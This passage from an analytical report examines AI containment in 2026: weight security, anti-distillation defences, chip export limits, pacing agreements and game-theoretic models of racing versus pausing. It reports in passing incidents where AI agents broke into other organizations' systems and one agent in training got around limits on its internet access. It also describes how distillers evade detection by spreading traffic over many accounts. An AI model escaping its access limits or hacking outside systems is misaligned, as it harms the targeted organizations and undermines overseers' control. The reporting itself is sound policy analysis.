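| Measures against distillation | Bulk collection of a model's answers | Smaller collections and conversations bought from others |
| Chip export limits | Training and running agents on a large scale | Smuggling, domestic chips and more efficient methods |

### Methods are hard to keep secret

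A company loses almost nothing by withholding a paper, but the secret may not last long once rivals know that the method works. RoseTTAFold, for example, came fairly close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy before AlphaFold 2's details were public. Secrecy also keeps the method from university researchers who might find a flaw in it.

U.S. trade-secret law lets a company sue anyone who steals a secret the company took reasonable steps to protect. But rivals are still free to invent the same method independently, or to work it out by studying a product they obtained honestly. A lawsuit also usually comes after the rival has learned the secret, and an American court has little power over a laboratory in China.

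### Guarding the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), written for the research organization RAND, sets out the usual five-level scale for the security of model weights. Each level describes the attackers a laboratory should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a modest, opportunistic effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
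| 4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

Limiting how fast data can leave a computer cluster helps protect model weights, because they are large files. If the weights take up two terabytes and the laboratory lets out only one megabyte a second, a thief needs about 23 days to copy them, which gives security staff time to notice. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025. Such limits do little to protect research secrets, because a 100-kilobyte note on how to design training tasks gets out in a tenth of a second at the same speed. Many employees also need to read such notes to do their jobs, whereas few need direct access to the weights.

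Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum estimated in 2025 that AI companies reach level two or three. Outsiders can't easily check whether companies have improved since, because publishing the details of a defence helps attackers. Anthropic's code leak and OpenAI's slow discovery of what its agents were doing in July are not reassuring. Neither incident is known to have released weights, but a company that is slow to notice its own agents' activity may also be slow to notice a spy.

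Better security slows research. RAND's recommendations for the top security level include isolating the network that stores the weights, which would make it harder to experiment on the agent or sell access to it. A laboratory five months ahead of its nearest rival may be reluctant to give up two of those months for security, even though a theft could erase the whole lead.

### The dispute over releasing weights

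Security can't contain a model whose developer publishes the weights. A government could require a licence to release the most capable models, or make developers wait until outsiders had tested them. Such caution makes sense because developers can't recall a model once they release it. But either rule would bind only developers within that government's reach, and most Chinese laboratories publish their weights. An American limit on releases would therefore contain an ability only as long as no foreign developer had published a model with the same ability.

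American companies disagree about open weights. *Anthropic is isolated in every AI fight, and winning anyway* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic as isolated on this and most other disputes over AI policy. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July intensified the debate. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) describes two camps in Washington. One wants to restrict Chinese models or ban them from American infrastructure because of security risks and intellectual property theft. The other includes many software engineers who rely on these models and fear the consequences of losing them. The investor Bill Gurley argues that any licensing of open models goes against the free-market principles behind American innovation.

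Banning Chinese models from American infrastructure would do little to contain the know-how, though it might protect American companies from hidden flaws in the models. Criminals abroad could still download the weights, and so could criminals in America who ignored the ban. American companies that obeyed it would lose a cheap tool for their work, including defence.

### Closing off distillation

American laboratories have had more measurable success against distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) says early evidence suggests that the company's new methods have cut the data distillers collect "by around 90 to 99%".

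The methods mainly protect the reasoning that Claude writes out before it answers. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic as calling these transcripts the most valuable data for distillers. Hindustan Times reports that an exploit that came to light in August gave Chinese firms access to the reasoning of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic now restricts how reasoning transcripts move between conversations and accounts. A two-stage filter looks for attempts to extract them, and the company bans or limits accounts that keep trying. Since 24 September it has also charged for some requests it blocks, so failed attempts can cost distillers money. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic has banned some accounts less than two hours after a campaign began.

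Anthropic measured these results itself, and it can count only the extraction it detects. The figure also seems to cover only part of Claude's output. According to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, the number of reasoning tokens extracted fell to between a tenth and a hundredth of its earlier level. Some distillers may have moved to another company's model.

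Even a 99% cut in exchanges might leave a large firm with enough to learn from. Cutting Alibaba's campaign of over 151 million exchanges by 90 to 99% would have left between 1.5 million and 15 million, and DeepSeek trained its small models on only 800,000 examples. A firm that chose its questions carefully could learn a good deal from the remaining exchanges, although final answers are less useful without the reasoning.

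Distillers can also become harder to detect by spreading their traffic over more accounts. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that Alibaba's campaign used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts and peaked at almost three million exchanges a day. The accounts shared a single fixed prompt for extracting reasoning, which let Anthropic attribute them all to one effort. At the peak, each account averaged over 800 exchanges a day. Over 100,000 accounts, the same traffic would average about 30 each, much closer to an ordinary customer's use. Jacob Klein of Anthropic says in Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic* that some organizations, including Moonshot, create tens or even hundreds of thousands of fraudulent accounts.

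Instead of querying the model, a distiller could buy conversations that other people have had with it. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this route harder to block than direct attacks. Clubic reports that Anthropic admits it does not know how long its defences will hold. Klein thinks distillation is very hard to stop completely but worth slowing.

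The cost to Anthropic is uncertain. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports a figure from the company's filing for its stock-market listing. In the first nine months of 2026, 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue, or between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, came from customers it had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. These customers probably include other AI laboratories, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, but they need not all be distillers. Anthropic did not predict how much of this revenue it would lose, though Hindustan Times writes that the new measures might lead it to give up about 5 to 7% of its revenue.

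These measures also cause problems for honest customers. Anthropic claims that its filter wrongly blocks fewer than one in 1,000 legitimate requests, which could still mean hundreds of mistakes per million. Some developers have had to rewrite software that relied on Claude's reasoning transcripts.

A measure announced in June could do more damage to trust. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it would make Claude Fable 5 less effective at helping to develop competing models, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Secrecy makes the safeguard harder to evade, but a researcher who gets a poor result can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or Anthropic has suppressed it, which makes Claude's ability to do AI research harder to test.

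The US government has also threatened penalties. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and additions to the Entity List would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to theft, The Straits Times reports. American firms need a licence to supply foreign organizations on that list. The threat may have had some effect, since Chinese developers have asked their industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organized collection.

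Fedasiuk thinks the government should punish fraud, not distillation itself. He argues that a ban would be unenforceable because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He also argues that models nobody could distil, if developers could build them, would protect two or three leading laboratories and disadvantage everyone else. He expects that stopping distillation attacks would slow Chinese progress but not halt it. That fits the estimates that China's lag, now about six months, would roughly double without distillation.

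### Limiting chips

Export limits on chips restrict what a follower can do with know-how, though they don't conceal it. They matter because compute accounts for most of the performance of the best models, and because a follower needs chips both to train agents and to run them.

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened these limits. Companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil will need American licences to obtain the most advanced chips, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that the rule also restricts exports to data centres that supply "significant volumes" of computing power to companies from countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Operators of data centres with American chips must also check their customers more closely.

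The rule responds to two ways around the earlier limits. Chinese companies have rented computing power in countries such as Malaysia, so the chips never had to enter China. Smugglers have also bought chips supposedly for use in one country and sent them to another. wallstreet-online's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* describes a US indictment alleging that the accused used hair dryers to move serial-number labels from real servers to dummies, to hide that the real ones had gone to China. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports suspicions that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China.

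Enforcement of the rule will depend on political will, and officials are divided. Bessent has accused the Commerce Department of holding back tighter controls. In an unusual note, the department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had drafted the rule. President Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, saying that he had not wanted to damage relations with China. If officials relax the limit whenever trade talks go well, it will delay a follower less than it would if enforced as written.

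China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and promised unspecified measures to defend the country's interests. In September, before the rule, China had warned of countermeasures if America tried to constrain its AI models, according to Martindale.

By a rough calculation, chip limits that leave a follower with a quarter of the compute it needs to train the month-long agent might delay it by about nine months to two years. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the follower can train the agent with the chips it has after log 4 / log 3 years, or about 15 months. The wait is two years if efficiency doubles each year and about nine months if it grows sixfold. It will be shorter if the follower also gets more chips. The estimates from 80,000 Hours imply that each fourfold difference in compute adds only about six and a half months to China's lag.

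Chip limits and measures against distillation work better together than separately. A developer with few chips has more reason to distil. A former Alibaba engineer told The Straits Times that distillation is appealing because an American model can solve a hard problem once and the answer can be reused many times in training. If chips and distillation are both restricted, the developer can't easily use one to make up for the other, but it will have a stronger reason to develop its own chips and methods.

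Export limits can also apply to finished models, and they can disrupt access at home as well as abroad. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all its customers, including those in America, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The government later lifted the restrictions.

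### What outsiders can no longer see

A laboratory can prevent distillation altogether by keeping its agent for its own research instead of selling it, so that rivals get no answers to copy. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 of them expected developers to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. This is a small sample of opinions, but the prediction is commercially plausible, because keeping such a model private may protect a lead worth more than the revenue from selling it.

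So far companies have mostly delayed releases rather than cancelled them. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch. A six-week gap matters little if models improve slowly, but if agents make research several times faster, publicly available systems could be far behind those inside the laboratory. Such exclusive access is also one of the routes to a coup.

Governments already have trouble getting evidence in time. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report*. If policymakers act before they understand a risk, their measures may fail or do harm, but if they wait for firm evidence, the harm they want to prevent may happen first. The report adds that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. Evidence is even harder to get when a company uses a model only internally, because customers can't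 notice failures and outside researchers can't test the model. If OpenAI and the testing firm had kept the accidents of July and October secret, nobody else could have learned from them.

Secrecy also leaves rivals guessing about each other's strength. In the race models, hiding capabilities sometimes reduces corner-cutting, but those models assume that each side knows the range of its rival's possible strength. A government that sees an American laboratory stop publishing and selling its best work may assume the worst, as the US Air Force did about Soviet missiles. Secrecy also makes an agreement harder to reach, since neither side can see whether the other is keeping it.

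Cutting followers off from leading models may make them more dangerous in the long run. Hindustan Times compares Chinese laboratories to a water-skier, who can keep up with the boat but never overtake it. Some Chinese researchers think that AI systems able to build their own successors may need sophisticated infrastructure that laboratories relying on distillation, which means training on another model's answers, will not have. A laboratory used to copying may never build it. ByteDance has given up distillation to become self-sufficient, and tighter American measures push its competitors in the same direction. They would fall further behind at first, but if one of them later found a better method, it could overtake the leaders, who would know less about its work than about a model trained on their own models' answers.

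This is a reason for doubt, but not for allowing distillation. Chinese companies already do their own serious research, and nobody has shown that copying makes them do less. Anthropic's defences also have the more immediate purpose of keeping hacking skills from being copied. Zhipu distilled such skills from leading American models for its GLM-5.3, according to The Tribune's account of Anthropic's statement, and a US government centre assessed the result as the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far.

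### Bostrom's analysis of openness

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) examines whether the world would benefit if developers shared more. He considers openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately, because a developer can be open about one and secretive about another.

Bostrom expects more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term. A method does not wear out with use, so sharing it lets more people benefit at almost no extra cost. Companies may invest less in research if their rivals can copy the results, but Bostrom argues that they have other reasons to do research openly. Doing so attracts scientists who want to publish, helps staff understand advances made elsewhere, and can increase demand for other things the company sells.

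The long-term effects of openness are harder to judge. Openness probably brings advanced AI sooner, which is good for people alive today who might otherwise die before they could benefit. Someone who cares equally about all future generations will care less about when advanced AI arrives and more about whether the transition goes well. From that perspective, Bostrom's main worry is that openness makes the race closer. Sharing source code, science and possibly information about capabilities shrinks the leader's lead, which makes it more likely that only a developer who skips slow precautions can win.

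Openness also makes it harder for one group to monopolize advanced AI, which Bostrom counts in its favor, though a world with many powerful groups has its own dangers. He thinks openness about safety techniques and goals is plausibly good in both the short and long term. His conclusion about safety techniques needs qualifying for controllable agents, because some methods that prevent accidents also make an agent more useful to a criminal or a dictator.

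Bostrom wrote when leading laboratories still published much of their research, so the choice he analysed was whether to become more open. In 2026 companies publish much less about their best models, but rivals still learn from these companies by distilling their models and hiring their staff. A leader that stops publishing therefore gains less of the extra lead Bostrom described than it would if know-how still spread mainly through papers.

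### Time gained, and what to do with it

Containment is most valuable when it gives a careful leader time it would otherwise lack. If a laboratory spends four months on checks and its nearest rival is five months behind, it finishes the checks with a one-month lead. Increasing the rival's lag to eight months would leave it with a four-month lead. Delay also reduces the number of copies without safeguards while researchers look for better control methods. Imperfect measures can also help. Cutting distillation by 90% for a year may be worthwhile even if distillers then find a way around the restrictions.

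But the extra three months improve safety only if the leader uses them for safety work. It could instead use them to build a stronger agent, or to gather power while nobody can match it. Anthropic has promised to delay development when it has a significant lead, so containment could give it more time for safety work. But that promise covers only Anthropic, and it applies only if Anthropic can tell that no competitor is close.

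The best evidence for openness comes from safety research. Chen and colleagues tested their repairs for misbehaviour on a small open-weight model, so any laboratory can repeat the work. O'Brien and colleagues needed full control of training to show that leaving dangerous biology out of the data makes a model harder to misuse. Outside researchers can't run such experiments on a model that they reach only through a company's service, or on one that the company keeps private. With open models, customers can also leave a supplier they distrust, and defenders can examine and adapt a model without the company's permission.

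Some of these benefits depend less than others on having the strongest weights. A researcher studying how agents learn to cheat can often use last year's model, while a thief or a hostile state wants this year's. So there is a good case for keeping the weights of the most capable agents closed at first and releasing them, if at all, once models of similar ability are common. Methods for sealing test environments can be public from the start.

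Information about what the strongest agents can do is harder to handle, because it helps governments prepare but also helps rivals decide what to build. A laboratory can reduce this conflict by giving inspectors the details and the public a summary. Anthropic has promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed is an early example. But Anthropic decided what METR had to redact, and an inspector who depends on a company's consent can lose access when the findings become awkward. A law that guaranteed access and protected trade secrets would address this within one country, but America and China would each still have to trust inspectors who might be spies.

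## Can the leaders slow down without being overtaken?

A leader can probably slow down for some months before a follower overtakes it. To slow down for longer, it needs its rivals to slow down too, and some way to check that they do. If the leader and its nearest rival both stopped for a year, each could do far more safety work without losing ground to the other. Many people in the industry asked for such an arrangement in 2026, but by late November the American and Chinese governments had not announced one.

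### Calls for pacing, and a few pauses

Pacing means developing AI more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), describes the letter as urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need. So the signatories were asking first for the ability to slow down together.

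Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps, according to the news agency ANI: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also expressed support. Outside evaluators need not slow a company down much, but the other two steps would, and they require competitors and then governments to act together.

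OpenAI and Anthropic had already each paused some work on their own after their agents broke into other organizations' systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week halt in August to the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. The company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that it stopped outside hacking tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training, testing and running its most capable models with tools. That pause did not delay the company for long, and it later released GPT-6.2 Astra. Both companies paused to fix problems after accidents, and a company can do that for a few weeks without any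 promise from its rivals.

President Trump opposes a general slowdown. In September he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In an August essay cited by Rendall and colleagues, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and colleagues reply that at most one country can win a race to superintelligence, that the winner may not be America, and that China does not yet appear bent on racing. If they are right about China, an American rush could push it to start.

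Other critics distrust the companies. Fudenberg and Koh mention warnings from the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. A slowdown that the leaders negotiated among themselves would tend to preserve their lead over smaller developers, whether or not it improved safety.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

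Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In Washington they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are almost identical. The American statement promises the next exchange "by November" and uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese one says "in November" and keeps the word AI.

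The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November was the obvious occasion for talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the summit that they would aim to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and establish the warning channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The next day Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions and not to let AI take major military actions on its own. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement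 released after the talks includes this agreement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes an agreement in principle on an incident channel, whose scope and operation are still unclear.

None of these accounts mentions a limit on how fast either country develops AI. Trump did say, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), that both leaders want "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but none that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Bessent treated the military agreement as separate from the technology race and insisted that America must stay ahead. The new American chip limits had come only three days before the leaders met.

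The military agreement could make an accidental war less likely if both sides keep it, but it doesn't stop either side from racing to build more capable agents. The incident channel could matter more for a future pause, because a government that sees suspicious activity needs a way to ask about it before reacting. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

### When two firms would choose to pace

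Government action might not be necessary if slowing down were in the companies' own interest. Fudenberg and Koh use a model of two competing firms to study when it would be. The firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other, whereas the teams in older race models choose their precautions only once.

Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a full pause) to 1 (racing). The safety threshold, the highest capability that existing safety methods can handle, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. Nobody is in danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, a disaster may strike at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The danger depends only on the more advanced firm's capability, so a firm that slows down while an equal rival speeds ahead loses profit without becoming any safer.

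A firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β. If two equal firms both race, their profits grow at α − β. If both keep exactly to the safety threshold, profits grow more slowly, at *g*(α − β), but the firms run no risk. Let *r* be the rate at which the firms discount future profits and *h* the hazard, or rate of disaster, that they face when racing. Measured in years of current profit, each firm's expected future profits are then worth

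1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)) if both pace, and

1 / (*r* − (α − β) + *h*) if both race.

Pacing is worth more than racing when the hazard *h* is greater than (1 − *g*)(α − β), the growth the firms give up by slowing down. With *r* = 0.3, α − β = 0.2 and *g* = 0.5, pacing is worth 5. Racing is worth 6.67 at a hazard of 0.05 a year (about a 5% chance of disaster each year) and 3.33 at a hazard of 0.2 (about 18%). The two are worth the same at a hazard of 0.1. If the hazard rises as the firms move further above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

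This comparison identifies the outcome both firms would prefer, but what each firm does depends on what it expects of the other. The firms' Nash equilibria have two cutoffs. The lower one is the same (1 − *g*)(α − β). Below it, either firm could gain by breaking away and racing, so joint pacing cannot last. Between the lower cutoff and the upper one, (1 − *g*)α, pacing and racing are both equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is still an equilibrium but racing at all times is not.

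The table continues the example with α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, which put the cutoffs at 0.1 and 0.25.

| Yearly hazard | Value of pacing together | Value of racing together | Which can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 6.67 | Racing |
| 0.2 | 5 | 3.33 | Either |
| 0.3 | 5 | 2.5 | Pacing, but not constant racing |

The upper cutoff is higher because a firm gains less from slowing down alone. When both firms slow down, each gives up some growth but avoids the damage its rival's extra progress would have done. If the rival always races, a firm that slows down still suffers that damage. It can gain from slowing down only if it is ahead, because it is then safe until the rival catches up, and only if the danger is great enough to make a short period of safety worth the lost lead.

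So at a hazard of 0.2, two firms could race because each expects the other to, even though both would be much better off pacing. Public support for Amodei's proposal might change those expectations, but a chief executive who privately intended to race would also have good reason to express support. A more convincing option is for each firm to threaten to race from then on if its rival stops pacing, and to keep pacing until that happens. When the hazard is between the cutoffs, this threat is enough to sustain pacing without government intervention.

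Better safety research also helps. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, firms that pace give up only a fifth of their speed, so the cutoffs in the example fall to 0.04 and 0.1. Constant racing is then no longer an equilibrium at a hazard of 0.2.

But the firms may start too far above the threshold. If they stop, their existing systems remain dangerous until safety methods catch up, and their profits don't grow in the meantime. In the example with *g* = 0.5 and a hazard of 0.2, waiting *T* years and then pacing is worth 2 + 3e^(−*T*/2), which is less than the 3.33 from racing once the wait exceeds about 1.6 years. Firms that would have agreed to pace early may therefore refuse later, even though the danger is the same. The break-ins of 2026 suggest that the leaders' agents are already ahead of the methods for controlling them, though nobody can measure by how much.

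### Why hidden models make pacing harder

A firm's threat to race deters its rival only if the firm can tell when the rival has started racing. In an extended version of their model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new system stays inside the company for a fixed time, during which the rival cannot see it and it produces neither profit nor danger. A firm can therefore race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. That lead is permanent, because both firms race at full speed from then on.

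The more dangerous racing is, the longer the delay that pacing can survive. Applying their formula to the example gives a limit of about 4.6 years at a hazard of 0.2, but only about eight months at 0.12 and four months at 0.11. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview to themselves for six weeks, and pacing would survive a delay of that length in all three cases. A laboratory that kept its strongest agents for its own research for a year would undermine pacing at hazards of 0.12 and 0.11. Pacing survives any delay if the hazard is above the upper cutoff, and fails even without a delay if the hazard is below the lower one.

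Fudenberg and Koh point out that evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay, so Amodei's first step might make his second more achievable. For this to work, the evaluators would have to tell rivals, or at least a regulator the rivals trust, how far each company had got.

The model has only two firms, and safety in it improves at the same rate whatever they do. With more firms, each would have to watch more rivals, and any of them could end the pacing. The firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, and they would pace more readily if they cared about everyone else's losses too. The model also doesn't rule out the critics' suspicion, since its firms pace when it is profitable, which is also when they would ask the government for help in pacing.

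### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between America and China. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models countries directly and asks how long two of them could keep to an agreed pause.

In Gan's model, the follower advances by doing its own research and by picking up the leader's know-how, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so the follower gains less from it as it catches up.

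Suppose a follower is six months behind and just keeping pace, with a fifth of its progress coming from its own research and the rest from diffusion. If the leader halts, the follower at first covers a month's worth of progress every month. By the time it has closed half the gap, diffusion has halved, and the follower covers only 0.6 months' worth. Towards the end it has little but its own research, which gives it 0.2. If own research adds *a* each month and diffusion closes a share δ of the gap *G*, catching up takes

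ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*) / δ months.

With *a* = 0.2, *G* = 6 and δ = 0.8/6, this is about 12 months, twice the original lead. On the same assumptions, a laboratory that was five months ahead and halted for four months of checks would keep a lead of about two months' progress instead of one.

A leader that slows down can stay ahead longer than one that stops. It keeps its place as long as it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In Gan's main scenario, that is only 13% of the leader's full speed. But its lead would shrink almost to nothing, leaving it no time to react if the follower sped up.

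The timing of the leader's slowdown also matters. In the same scenario, if the follower is ignored, a ceiling on monthly risk reduces the chance that the leader's systems cause a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But it raises the chance that either country's systems cause one from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader mostly near the end, when its systems are most powerful, which gives the follower time to build equally powerful systems with less safety knowledge.

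A one-year pause reduces the overall chance of catastrophe to 29% if the leader pauses alone and to 27% if both countries pause, so cooperation adds little in the first year. It matters for longer pauses, because the leader cannot safely pause alone for more than a year, while a two-year joint pause reduces the chance to 7%. But these figures assume that all danger ends when the first country completes its development. If the follower's systems remain dangerous after that, the chance of catastrophe with a two-year joint pause is 79%.

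### Why an agreed pause gets harder to keep

During a joint pause, each country would like to advance in secret while the other waits. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it advances and the other never responds, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. A country that gets caught in time ends up with 1.0, because its rival starts racing again. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught in time is at least

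(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%.

"In time" means before the follower, cheating in secret, catches up with the paused leader. If the follower started cheating at the beginning of the pause, this would take 12 months. But both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that their compute doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. The follower would need 8.6 months if it began after a year of pausing and 5.7 if it began after two, even though the visible gap had not changed.

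Inspectors then have less time to find a secret programme, so they must spend more on searching. With Gan's monitoring costs, the benefits of cooperation cover this expense only while the follower would need at least 6.9 months to catch up. The agreement can be sustained until month 18.9, or until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. The model stops at month 31.8 because Gan plans a 36-month pause, which by then would end before the follower could catch up.

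| Change to Gan's main scenario | Last month in which the agreement is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| A country needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
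| The follower keeps pace through its own research alone | It cannot start |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month secret head start is decisive | 12.4 |

Nobody has measured the inputs behind these dates. Gan took the six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up time and the 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the 12 months are an assumption of the model, not a finding. The share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion, 81% at the start, is just the value that makes the lag and the catch-up time consistent. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs as illustrations, and writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control.

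The model also assumes that a follower gains something important by overtaking a paused leader. In the simulation, a leader that pauses for the full 36 months and then restarts still finishes first, in month 39.6. If only finishing first matters, the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating.

Greater danger can make Gan's agreement harder to keep. The payoffs above assume that a race is moderately risky. If countries instead expect the scenario's 80% chance of catastrophe from racing, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart after catching a cheat. Its threat to restart is then not credible, so no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. Safety research during the pause makes a race less deadly, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. Even then, the agreement can be sustained only until month 10.4.

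The most useful part of the model is its explanation of why a pause weakens with time, which depends less on the exact numbers. A treaty that stopped training but let both sides keep adding chips would give them more and more computing power to use if they broke it. Limiting new chips as well should slow this buildup, though Gan treats the growth of compute as fixed. Measures against copying also help. Halving the rate of diffusion extends the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, and cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter extends it to 13.5.

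### What inspectors would have to check

Gan discusses Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, as an example of a verified pause. America and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country would declare its compute, and inspectors would count the chips and audit the data centres. Training would happen only in audited clusters, and research would be open to scrutiny. The five-year pause would be much longer than the 36 months in Gan's main example.

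Large training runs are the easiest part of AI development to check, because they need many chips working together. Reinforcement learning is harder to recognize from outside, since an agent practising tasks uses chips in much the same way as an agent serving customers. Research on better methods may be harder still to detect, because it can advance through small experiments. If a pause stopped only the large runs, both countries could accumulate improvements and use them all at once when the pause ended.

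Verification also requires judging whether a violation matters and having time to respond. Gan cites an American assessment of how to verify START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, which distinguished these from collecting information. In the case of the month-long agent, inspectors might find an undeclared cluster quickly but then spend months arguing over whether it was training a successor or forecasting the weather.

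Gan counts only the resources that monitoring requires, but inspection can also reveal too much. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who learns enough about a cluster to confirm that nobody is training a new agent there may also learn how the existing one works. Verification could then spread the know-how that the pause was supposed to keep from becoming more dangerous.

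Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might help monitor agreements and allow countries to make binding commitments. An AI inspector could in principle examine secret records and report only whether they showed a violation. But both countries would have to trust the inspector, and they would be negotiating a pause partly because they did not yet know how to build AI systems that deserve such trust.

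### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader could also share AI knowledge with a follower that agrees not to race. Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager analyse this bargain in *The IAEA Solution* (2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a precedent. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and in return get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the agency inspects their facilities.

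An invented example shows how both sides could gain if the leader shares the benefits of success. If they race, the leader has a 50% chance of winning and the follower 30%, with a 20% chance of disaster. Each side values its own success at 1, the other's at 0.2 and a disaster at 0, so the race is worth 0.56 to the leader and 0.40 to the follower. If the follower stays out, the leader succeeds safely and gets 1, but the follower gets only 0.2, so it prefers to race. If the leader shares enough to raise the follower's payoff to 0.45, and this lowers the leader's payoff to 0.75, both do better than in the race because they avoid the risk of disaster.

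The main objection is that the follower may take the knowledge and race anyway. If the knowledge raises its chance of winning to 50% and lowers the leader's to 30%, racing is worth 0.56 to the follower, more than the 0.45 it gets by keeping the bargain. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, shows how civilian help can serve a weapons programme, although India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It made the plutonium for the test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

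A leader can reduce this risk by sharing things that are useful but of little help in a race, such as new medicines, access to a supervised agent, or methods for sealing test environments. It can also share in instalments and stop if the follower breaks its promise. However, a follower will often most want the knowledge that would help it catch up.

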